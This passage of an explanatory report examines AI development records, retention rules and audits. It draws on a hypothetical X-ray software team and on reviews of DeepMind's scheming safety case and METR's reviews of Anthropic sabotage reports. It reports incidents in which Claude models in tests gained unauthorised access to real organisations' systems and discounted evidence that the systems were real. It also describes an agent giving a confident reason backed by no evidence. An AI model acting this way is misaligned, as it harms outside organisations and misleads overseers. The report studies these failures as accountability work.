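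*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recording what a team tried. A scientist posts a full plan for each candidate run before training starts, and a ledger keeps every plan with its verdict, including the rejected ones. A checker then replays randomly chosen segments of the run. If the scientist fabricated a share s of the segments and can't predict which ones will be checked, checking k of them exposes the fraud with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. If one-fifth of the segments are fabricated, 14 checks expose the fraud about 96% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fabricated runs from statistics alone, but this failed when the forger copied the statistics of a genuine run.

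Their networks had at most 500,000 parameters, and checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of one retraining. The ledger also has a large gap by design, because scientists may explore as much as they like before they post a plan. If the X-ray team tried 30 settings in private and posted only the best, the ledger would record that run accurately but omit the other 29. Some early privacy is reasonable, since few people experiment freely when every failure is recorded, but it leaves readers with the usual problem of unreported runs.

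None of these systems captures why a team chose its data or settings. Someone still has to write that down.

### How long to keep the record

Retention rules differ in length and, more importantly, in when the period begins. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep records for ten years from the day the system goes on the market. The PCAOB requires auditors to keep theirs for seven years from the day they allow a company to use their report. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to keep their safety protocols and test records for as long as they deployed a model, plus five years.

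The table applies these periods to the X-ray software, assuming the team releases it in April 2026 and the hospital stops using it in April 2038.

| Rule | Period | The team could delete the file in |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | 7 years from release | April 2033 |
| AI Act | 10 years from going on the market | April 2036 |
| RAISE Act as signed | Time in use plus 5 years | April 2043 |

If a patient were harmed in 2037, the team could already have lawfully destroyed the file under either fixed period. New York's original rule was the best of the three for investigators, but the state has since replaced that version of the Act with an amended one containing the five-year rule for redacted text mentioned earlier.

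The PCAOB's rule improves on the others by also covering audits that the auditor could not complete, whose records must be kept for seven years from the day the work stopped. The AI Act's retention period starts only when a system reaches the market, so it does not cover a model that the X-ray team abandoned in 2025 because it missed too many collapses in elderly patients. Those records would be useful to the next team that tries the same design.

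Keeping everything for decades conflicts with privacy. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts and point out that the audit trail of a medical AI agent may contain intimate information about patients. They suggest layered audit trails, limits on who can open them, and retention rules that separate routine data from the evidence regulators need. The X-ray team could keep its reasons and results until some years after the last use and delete the patients' images sooner. If it kept a hash of each image, it could later confirm that a surviving copy was the one it had tested, but nobody could rerun the test from the hashes alone.

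### Documents drafted by AI

Language models have made long, consistent files easy to produce. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess compliance with the AI Act, includes a prompt for generating technical documentation. The prompt gives the model an extract from the Act, a short description of an AI system and a profile of how compliant the system should be, with instructions to keep the facts consistent and the numbers plausible in combination. This is fine for test material, but a firm could use much the same prompt to document work it had never done.

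AI tools can also check documents for gaps. In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) turned an early version of the AI Act's documentation rules into 65 questions. They then drafted documentation for two prototypes, one that approved credit and one that predicted medical spending. The drafts lacked about half of the required information. GPT-3.5 still rated both as fully compliant and praised a thorough account of risk management that neither draft contained. GPT-4 judged about 70% of the questions correctly, and DoXpert, a specialised tool, 81–83%.

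These models are now old, and current ones would probably find many more of the gaps. But the second half of the study raises a problem that better models won't solve, because neither a lawyer nor a language model can tell from a paragraph describing human oversight whether any takes place. The researchers filled the gaps that DoXpert had found, which roughly doubled the length of the files, and asked three legal experts to answer the same questions. By majority, the experts answered yes to 94% of the questions for the credit system and 82% for the medical one. Some of the new paragraphs described several layers of human oversight, although the credit system was a prototype assembled from tutorials. The experts judged what the documents contained, as the researchers had asked.

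The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter to a Michigan drug maker that had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA found that the firm had broken the rules by not reviewing these documents for accuracy and compliance. The firm had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors raised this, the firm said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear everything the AI produces.

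This case was extreme, since the inspectors also found insects and filth, and the rules broken apply to drug makers rather than AI developers. But the FDA's remedy would suit any design and development record. Before clearing a machine-written entry, the X-ray team should check each figure against its source and ask the person who made the decision whether the stated reason is right. The entry should name the model that drafted it, the person who checked it and anything that person corrected. The time stamps in the file would show if someone approved a 40-page document in nine seconds, which is too fast to have reviewed it.

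### Is an agent's stated reason a rationale?

When an AI agent writes code, it makes many small design decisions and will usually give a reason for any of them on request. Suppose an agent rewrites the part of the X-ray software that fetches images from the hospital's archive. It makes the software wait up to 30 seconds for each image, and explains that the archive can take up to 25 seconds to respond at busy times. The explanation is plausible, but the agent's log contains no measurement of the archive's response time and no document with that figure. The log shows that the agent first tried 10 seconds and a test failed, then tried 30 and the test passed.

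The agent's explanation isn't a rationale, because the evidence it cites doesn't exist. The log does contain a usable, if unimpressive, rationale: ten seconds failed a test, 30 seconds passed, and nobody tried anything in between. An engineer who reads this knows what to check next, whereas the agent's polished explanation would probably have led them to check nothing further.

Logs therefore need to include more than the final answer. Experts from 13 countries contributed to guidance on AI agents that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They advise developers to log an agent's inputs, its tool use and the results, and traces of its reasoning that show how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it looked up influenced its decisions.

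An agent's written reasoning needs the same caution as its explanation. Jenkins and colleagues argue that explanations and logs can support legal compliance only if they are faithful to what the system did. They warn that an agent may present "a confident narrative" that leads its supervisor to trust it too readily. Logged events, such as a failed test or an opened file, are much better evidence because other software recorded them.

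People invent reasons too, and readers of human entries have come to accept this. Agents are easier to check in one respect. A team can't have an engineer make the same decision again without something she knew at the time, but it can rerun an agent from the same starting point. It could run the agent 20 times with the original instructions and 20 times with a note that the archive always responds within two seconds. If the agent chooses about 30 seconds in both sets, the archive's speed was probably not the reason. This works only if the team has recorded the agent's exact version and instructions, and if the model's supplier still offers that version. There seems to be no study of how often agents' stated reasons for design decisions pass a check like this.

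The check would be too much trouble for most decisions. An agent's reason can still be useful, wherever it came from, if someone tests it. In the archive example, an engineer could measure the response times for a week. If they stay below 25 seconds, she can adopt the agent's reason under her own name and attach the measurements. Until then, the reason should appear in the record as the agent's unchecked explanation.

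## How auditors use the records

If no engineer measures the archive's response times, the agent's explanation stays in the record unchecked until someone outside the team, often an auditor, asks about it. Auditors usually start from the record because it is the quickest way to learn what a team claims to have done. They then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the team's own account.

### An audit of the X-ray software

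Helen Marsh works in the internal audit department of the company that makes the X-ray software. In September 2026 she has two weeks to audit it. She writes down her criteria before she opens the record, so that she can't adjust them to fit whatever the team did:

- Every decision that affects a hazard has a full entry.
- Every hazard has a test, with a result for the version in use.
- The final test supports the 2% limit.
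- The software at the hospital matches the version and settings that Clara Weiss approved.

The record has 240 decision entries, and the team marked 30 of them as affecting a hazard. Marsh reads all 30. She also draws 25 of the other 210 at random, since the team may have misjudged some of those, as the engineer who deleted the blurred X-rays did. A sample of this size is likely to reveal a common problem but can easily miss a rare one. If 21 of the 210 entries lack the evidence they cite, she has a 94% chance of drawing at least one of them. If only two do, the chance is 22%.

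Marsh also picks 20 settings from the released software and looks for the entry behind each one, because a sample drawn from the record can't include a decision that nobody recorded. She finds entries for 17 of them.

For every entry in her sample, the auditor follows the links to the evidence and reads it. The entry for the final test lists 11 misses, so she opens the raw output and counts them. For the hazard of images from unlisted machines, the links end at T31, a test that still has no result on file.

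Marsh then repeats a few tests, choosing ones that are easy to run and whose results would matter most if they were wrong. The final test again gives 11 misses on the same 1,000 images. She runs T31 on the company's test server, and all 200 images go to the front of the queue. The T31 result fills the gap from now on, but it doesn't show that Weiss had good grounds for accepting the remaining risk in April.

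The auditor interviews people one at a time and asks open questions, such as what they argued about most in the spring, then checks whether the record covers their answers. A radiographer at the hospital mentions that images from the new portable machine used to arrive marked "not scored", and that this stopped in August.

Because of that remark, Marsh goes to the hospital to compare the record with the system in use. The cut-off is 0.3, as it should be. But the list of approved machine types includes the portable machine, which is not on the list in the record. A support engineer had added it on 11 August to get rid of the "not scored" marks, so the model now scores a kind of image that was not in its training data. T31 had passed because the test server still had the old list.

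Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give a sample finding with six parts. Marsh's most serious finding would look like this in their format:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk rating | High |
| Finding | A support engineer added a portable machine to the approved list on 11 August. Nobody recorded, approved or tested the change. |
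| Impact | The model may score urgent images from this machine too low and leave them in the ordinary queue. |
| Recommendation | Remove the machine from the list today. Require Weiss's approval for any change to the list, and compare the live list with the record every week. |
| Management response | Accepted. The team removed the machine on 17 September and will start the weekly comparison by 1 October. |
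| Owner | Clara Weiss |

Marsh should also report what she left out. She read 25 of the 210 lesser entries, for instance, so she can't rule out isolated errors in the rest.

### Who the auditor works for

Marsh could walk into the hospital and read the live settings because her employer makes the software. An outsider would have had to ask, and might have received only documents. But readers may trust an outsider's report more.

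| | Internal audit | External review | Regulatory inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Employees or hired specialists with no part in the work | An outside organisation | A public authority |
| Who gets the results | The board and managers | The developer, and sometimes the public | The authority, which may be able to order changes |
| Access | In principle, everything | Whatever the developer agrees to share, or only what it has published | Whatever the law lets the authority demand |
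| Main threat to independence | The company pays the auditor's salary | The developer controls access and may control publication | Political or industry pressure |

These types can overlap. Gomez and colleagues think AI companies would gain the most flexibility from an internal head of audit who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists. The company could then restrict its most sensitive files to its own auditors while outsiders work on the rest. The arrangement needs clear rules about who is responsible for each finding, or nobody may be assigned to fix a serious problem.

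### Raji and colleagues' framework

The best-known early design for an internal AI audit is *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They wanted companies to audit a system before release, when they can still change or cancel it. Their audit has five stages, and each one produces or collects documents:

| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
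|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors examine the intended use and whom it could harm. | Ethics review of the use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | They find out who built what, and start to list possible failures. | Map of the people involved; interview notes; early failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | They gather the team's own documents. | Checklist; model cards; datasheets, which describe datasets |
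| Testing | They try to make the system fail. | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | They compare the results with the company's principles, and the team plans its fixes. | Remediation plan; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues borrowed the design history file, a collection of documents on how a company developed a product, from the medical device industry. Much of an audit under their framework consists of gathering documents that the developers should already have. If the developers never wrote them, the auditors have to rely on interviews.

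The paper illustrates the method with two hypothetical products, a tool for screening reports of child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. These examples make the documents easy to imagine, but they provide no evidence about how often such an audit would stop a harmful release.

### Four kinds of information

Gomez and colleagues wrote for the companies that build the most capable models. They divide the information an auditor might need into four kinds, which they adopted from earlier work on outside compliance reviews:

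| Kind | Examples | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board papers | Who is supposed to decide what |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Whether a safeguard could work as designed |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether people follow the procedures |
| Technical | Logs, test results, code, model weights | Whether automated safeguards work in practice |

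An auditor with only the first two kinds can judge a safeguard's design but not whether it works. Marsh needed an interview and the live settings to find the portable machine. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. They advise auditors who can't get the necessary information to offer only "limited assurance", a weaker finding than the usual "reasonable assurance", and to explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion.

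Technical information is the most dangerous to share, because someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without its safeguards. The paper suggests letting auditors examine it in a clean room, where they work on computers with no outside connection and can't copy anything. A company can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they can run. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, an outside testing group, read the normally hidden reasoning of two models.

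An appendix pairs evidence from each phase of a model's life with a test that an auditor could apply to it. These are some of the pairs:

| Phase | Evidence | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Safety framework | Look for documented cases in which it stopped or materially changed a decision |
| Governance | Unredacted board and committee minutes | Find out whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent |
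| Data | Data lineage, which shows where data came from and how the company processed it | Trace a worrying output back to its source |
| Data | Filtering logs | Confirm that the filters removed known kinds of harmful content |
| Development | Saved model weights | Confirm that the company released the same version it had tested for safety |
| Testing before release | Full reports of simulated attacks | Check that fixes address the underlying weakness, not just the prompts that exposed it |
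| After release | Incident reports | Check that incidents led to changes in the model, safeguards or policy |

The test of the safety framework is particularly good because a company can't pass it by writing a better framework. The auditor has to find a release the company delayed, a model it restricted or an experiment it cancelled. At the X-ray company, Weiss's decision to release the software only for the day shift would count, because she made it after Tom Hale objected.

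A company may have no record of its framework changing a decision because none of its models came near a limit. The auditor can find the models that came closest and check how the company handled each one. If a model crossed a limit in March and the company released it in April with no extra safeguards and no recorded discussion, the framework probably had no effect. The auditor should also decide beforehand what counts as a material change, or the company may cite a two-day delay as one.

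Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies make a major release about every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly audit would miss two out of three releases. They suggest keeping annual audits for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to approve a release, and adding reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. The paper is a design exercise, and its tables of evidence are illustrations that still need testing inside a company.

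### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from outside

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and concluded from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

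*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers then tried to refute the argument. The reviewers had backgrounds in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case before. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months.

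The auditors worked from public documents, mainly the safety case, DeepMind's general safety framework and the model card. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The two groups had little other contact.

The reviewers could not find several things they needed:

- The decision that the safety case supported. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to approve the model or had written it as exploratory research.
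- A definition of "severe harm". They supplied their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- The boundaries of the system. The safety case might have covered the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards.
- The setting. DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
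- The hazard analysis, the targets for reducing risk, and an estimate of the risk that remained.
- How long the argument would hold, given that DeepMind was working to improve some of the very abilities it relied on the model lacking.

The reviewers also attacked the argument directly. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty update, released without any stealth, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Their other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss was less than half of their own financial threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, and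 someone who wanted to cause such a failure might behave differently from an employee who made a mistake. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single approved change can do enormous damage, so DeepMind's assumption needed better support than the safety case gave it.

The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about the model's performance on the test tasks. They found only weak support for the key claim that the model would lack the same abilities in real use. One reason was that DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests.

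The reviewers spent much of their time rebuilding a hazard analysis and a system description that DeepMind could presumably have supplied much faster. They write that with closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing parts. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, but they applied the standard for a release decision to a paper that may have been research. The gaps they found don't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe, or even that DeepMind lacked the missing documents.

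An appendix lists what developers should give reviewers. Besides the items above, they should supply the following:

- the safety case as a structured argument, with its weakest parts marked
- the full test designs, including prompts, tools, the reasons for each pass mark, and any precautions against deliberate underperformance
- a plan that links each safety requirement to a test
- the changes that would make the argument invalid
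- sample logs, failures and near misses
- evidence that the safeguards were operating in the setting the argument covers

A team with a good design and development record would have most of this already. One recommendation seems to conflict with keeping such a record. The reviewers want the organisation, not named employees, to be the author of a safety case, partly because people find criticism of their own work uncomfortable. That is reasonable for the overall argument, since the organisation takes responsibility for the release, but the entries supporting it still need names so that an auditor knows whom to interview.

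### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has had much closer contact with a developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its report, an internal team's critique of it, and some of the underlying evidence. METR also interviewed key employees, sent written questions, and had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones.

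The next one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6 and took about three weeks. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of Anthropic's answers revealed problems. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check suggested that these were no worse than the others. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. It ultimately agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

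METR also reviewed Anthropic's five redactions. It considered their extent, the stated reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any point of disagreement. This review is useful because most readers can't see the redacted text. METR found the redactions broadly justified but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

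A third review found an error in a claim by tracing it to its evidence. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. It reported that none of them believed the model had reached the relevant threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given answers that suggested otherwise, and Anthropic had followed up with them. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's correspondence showed that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below the threshold and one missing.

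The survey's bigger weakness was that its lowest option was "<50% chance" within three months, so even 16 identical answers couldn't establish that the chance was very low. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no reports of the model automating a key field of research.

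As a condition of this access, Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 reviews. It let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

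### Tests that did not match their description

An auditor who checks only documents can find that they agree with each other even though all of them are wrong about the system. Something close to this happened in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find hidden information on a simulated network. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. Neither company knew. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

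An auditor who read only the prompt would have seen no sign of the problem. Reading random transcripts would probably not have helped either. Anthropic found that six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed were involved in the incidents, so an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the first run would have been a much easier check. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access, live monitoring, and a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

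The July review was incomplete. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Staff found the set while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, before the investigators had read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

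Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures and had accepted the models' written statements that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had reasoned with bias, discounting strong evidence that the systems were real, and it regretted relying so heavily on what they wrote. To test one model's statements, researchers restarted it from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw, much like the check suggested earlier for the X-ray agent. Stronger hints that the systems were real did little to change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

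METR is to investigate all four incidents. Its first agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### Commitments and bills in late 2026

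Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors. In September 2026 they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates they agreed to in December:

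| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They are also due a month before the standards they would presumably check, which is an odd order. If each company writes its own standards, clean reports on two companies may mean quite different things.

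Auditors have no agreed standard, as Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The reviews above partly support Chiodo's view. METR learned about the missing survey answer by corresponding with Anthropic, and the DeepMind reviewers lost time because they could ask so few questions. But Chiodo overstates the point, since those reviewers still found serious gaps using documents alone.

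Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo objects that the evaluators would make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. He also dislikes Amodei's plan to let Anthropic redact sensitive material, although Amodei rules out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Rotating the evaluators might limit these friendships, but evaluators would leave just as they were learning how the company works.

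California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on disclosure first. Companies design their own risk management but must disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to putting such laws into practice, calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. It counts the level of detail in companies' safety frameworks among the important early choices.

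The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance and publish the report with redactions, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

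A compliance auditor would establish whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, while a verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could therefore pass the compliance audit and fail the verifier's review. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists California's SB 53 among the targeted laws.

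## Whether documentation makes AI systems safer, and at what cost

Lawmakers who want AI companies audited assume that a system is safer when its builders write down their decisions and somebody reads them. The argument for this has four premises:

- Builders who have to write down a decision think about it more carefully.
- Readers of the record catch errors that its authors missed.
- People take more care when a record will show what they did.
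- After an accident, investigators learn from the record, and later systems improve.

These are four separate ways to prevent harm, so the conclusion could hold even if one or two premises were false. But all four work only if somebody acts on what is recorded. If an engineer records that the X-ray model does badly with portable machines and the hospital uses the model with those machines anyway, the record hasn't protected patients.

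The documentation schemes that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed were meant to inform the people who use a system, help teams talk to each other about risk, prompt ethical reflection, and improve development in general. Winecoff and Bogen call these ideas about how documentation helps "theories of change" and concede that evidence directly linking documentation to better governance is limited. Only 8 of the 37 schemes came with empirical evidence about their use.

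Direct evidence that documentation makes AI systems safer would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that 10% of AI medical devices cause a serious incident within five years, and that good records would cut this to 7%. A trial would need about 1,350 devices with good records and 1,350 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing existing companies would be cheaper but less convincing, since a company that keeps careful records probably also tests carefully. Most of the evidence therefore concerns a single premise of the argument for documentation or comes from accidents.

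### Writing and thinking

Winecoff and Bogen cite one encouraging study of people who write documentation. Wikipedia communities used a toolkit to discuss competing values and document trade-offs in a model's design, and the study found that this led to better-informed decisions. However, the discussion may have helped more than the document did.

Documentation looks less promising in everyday practice. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company. The researchers had them answer questions from a datasheet, a standard form for describing a dataset, and found that existing approaches to documenting data were "largely ad hoc and myopic". Winecoff and Bogen add that people can fill in a form without connecting it to any risk. Some misunderstand how bias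 arises and so write that it is irrelevant to their work.

The wording of the questions probably matters a good deal. Questions seem most likely to make people think when answering them requires a fact they don't yet have. The engineer who deleted 1,200 blurred X-rays could answer "Might this affect patients?" with a quick "no", but would have to open the images to answer "How many of 50 deleted images came from intensive care?"

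### Readers who catch errors

The evidence about readers is better. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers a problem from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted face recognition software to spot repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Each engineer had about 25 minutes to plan how to use a sample of 171 photos, while thinking aloud. Boyd had chosen the photos so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. Eleven engineers, picked at random, also received a datasheet that disclosed this imbalance and the fact that the people in the photos might not have consented.

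| When the engineer first mentioned an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before a direct question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| Only after the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The groups were so small that, even if the datasheet had no effect, chance would produce a gap in its favour at least as large as seven of 11 versus four of 12 about 15% of the time. Boyd classified the remarks herself and could see who had the datasheet. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers may have been unusually alert to problems involving race and policing.

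The individual sessions are more informative than the totals. One engineer joked through most of the datasheet and dismissed its contents as irrelevant to the task, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photos. The answer was "no", and the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." That answer prompted a concern that several paragraphs of description had not. The only person who never mentioned an ethical problem had not read the datasheet.

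All 12 engineers without a datasheet found a problem by the end of the interview. A colleague who asks "Do you see any ethical or legal issues here?" might therefore achieve much of what the document did, in less time. But a question can't supply facts the engineer lacks, such as where the photos came from.

Engineers who noticed a problem disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted equal numbers of photos from each group, others wanted the photos to match the shops' customers, and two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people. Many expressed concern about privacy or consent, but only two considered doing anything about it.

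The experiments on design rationale described earlier also suggest that readers use recorded reasons. But readers have to understand those reasons first. Winecoff and Bogen mention a study in which non-technical staff used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose.

People who read the documentation also need the power to act on it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the ability to intervene, an understanding of the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for raising and correcting problems. Even a perfect record provides only understanding. A radiologist who reads about the model's weakness on small lung collapses can't do much about it if the hospital's managers decide when to use the software.

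### What developers publish

Most large studies of AI documentation use public documents because researchers can get them. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a model card. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

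| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they trained a model much more often than how well it worked or where it failed. A keyword search may miss a limitation under an unusual heading, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Fewer cards, as a share of the total, were including a limitations or evaluation section. Environmental sections were becoming more common, and 542 of the 639 examples appeared to come from software that had trained the model and written part of its card automatically. Software can much more easily record the energy used in a training run than explain why a model is unsafe for children.

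Liang and colleagues also ran a trial. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. The cards made no clear difference in the first batch of 26 models, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29%, while those of the comparison group did not change significantly.

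This trial measured popularity, but a card that discloses a model's flaws should sometimes reduce downloads. If a card shows that a medical model missed half the cancers in elderly patients, a hospital that decides not to download the model has benefited from the documentation.

These cards are now four years old, and many came from hobbyists. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, instead scores large developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies between the two years, so the fall doesn't show that every developer became more secretive.

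Neither study is good evidence about internal files, because a developer may keep excellent records and publish almost nothing, or write an impressive public card from memory the week before release. The 14 interviews are more relevant but cover a single company. There seems to be no large study of internal AI records from 2025 or 2026, presumably because companies rarely let researchers read them. Outside reviewers such as METR do examine internal material, but only at one developer at a time.

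### Does being on record change conduct?

Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations typically don't prioritise documentation unless a regulator or client requires it. Staff often see it as less relevant to promotion than product work, and the people who write the documents are often not the ones who benefit from them. Under time pressure, some copy text from another system's documents. Outside pressure seems to make people write more, but it is less clear whether it changes how they build AI systems.

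One study that Winecoff and Bogen describe suggests why documentation might not make AI systems safer. Researchers observed a company whose staff labelled people in a dataset by race. The staff understood that racial identity is complicated, but the company still used fixed, mutually exclusive categories, largely because of business demands. Writing down their reservations could not give the staff the authority to change the labels.

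METR's reviews of Anthropic offer a more hopeful example, since Anthropic revised its risk report after METR criticised a draft. But the revision changed only the argument about the models. To show that accountability makes systems safer, researchers would need cases in which a developer changed a model, a safeguard or a release because it expected someone to read its documentation.

### Three accidents

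Older industries have had time to find out what happens when records fail, and independent investigators have examined some of the results in detail.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation in 1993. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced an earlier model's hardware interlocks with software, which one person had written with very little documentation. In 1986 an internal FDA memo noted that the software appeared to lack specifications and a test plan. AECL had written a safety analysis in 1983, but it excluded software errors. It still put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

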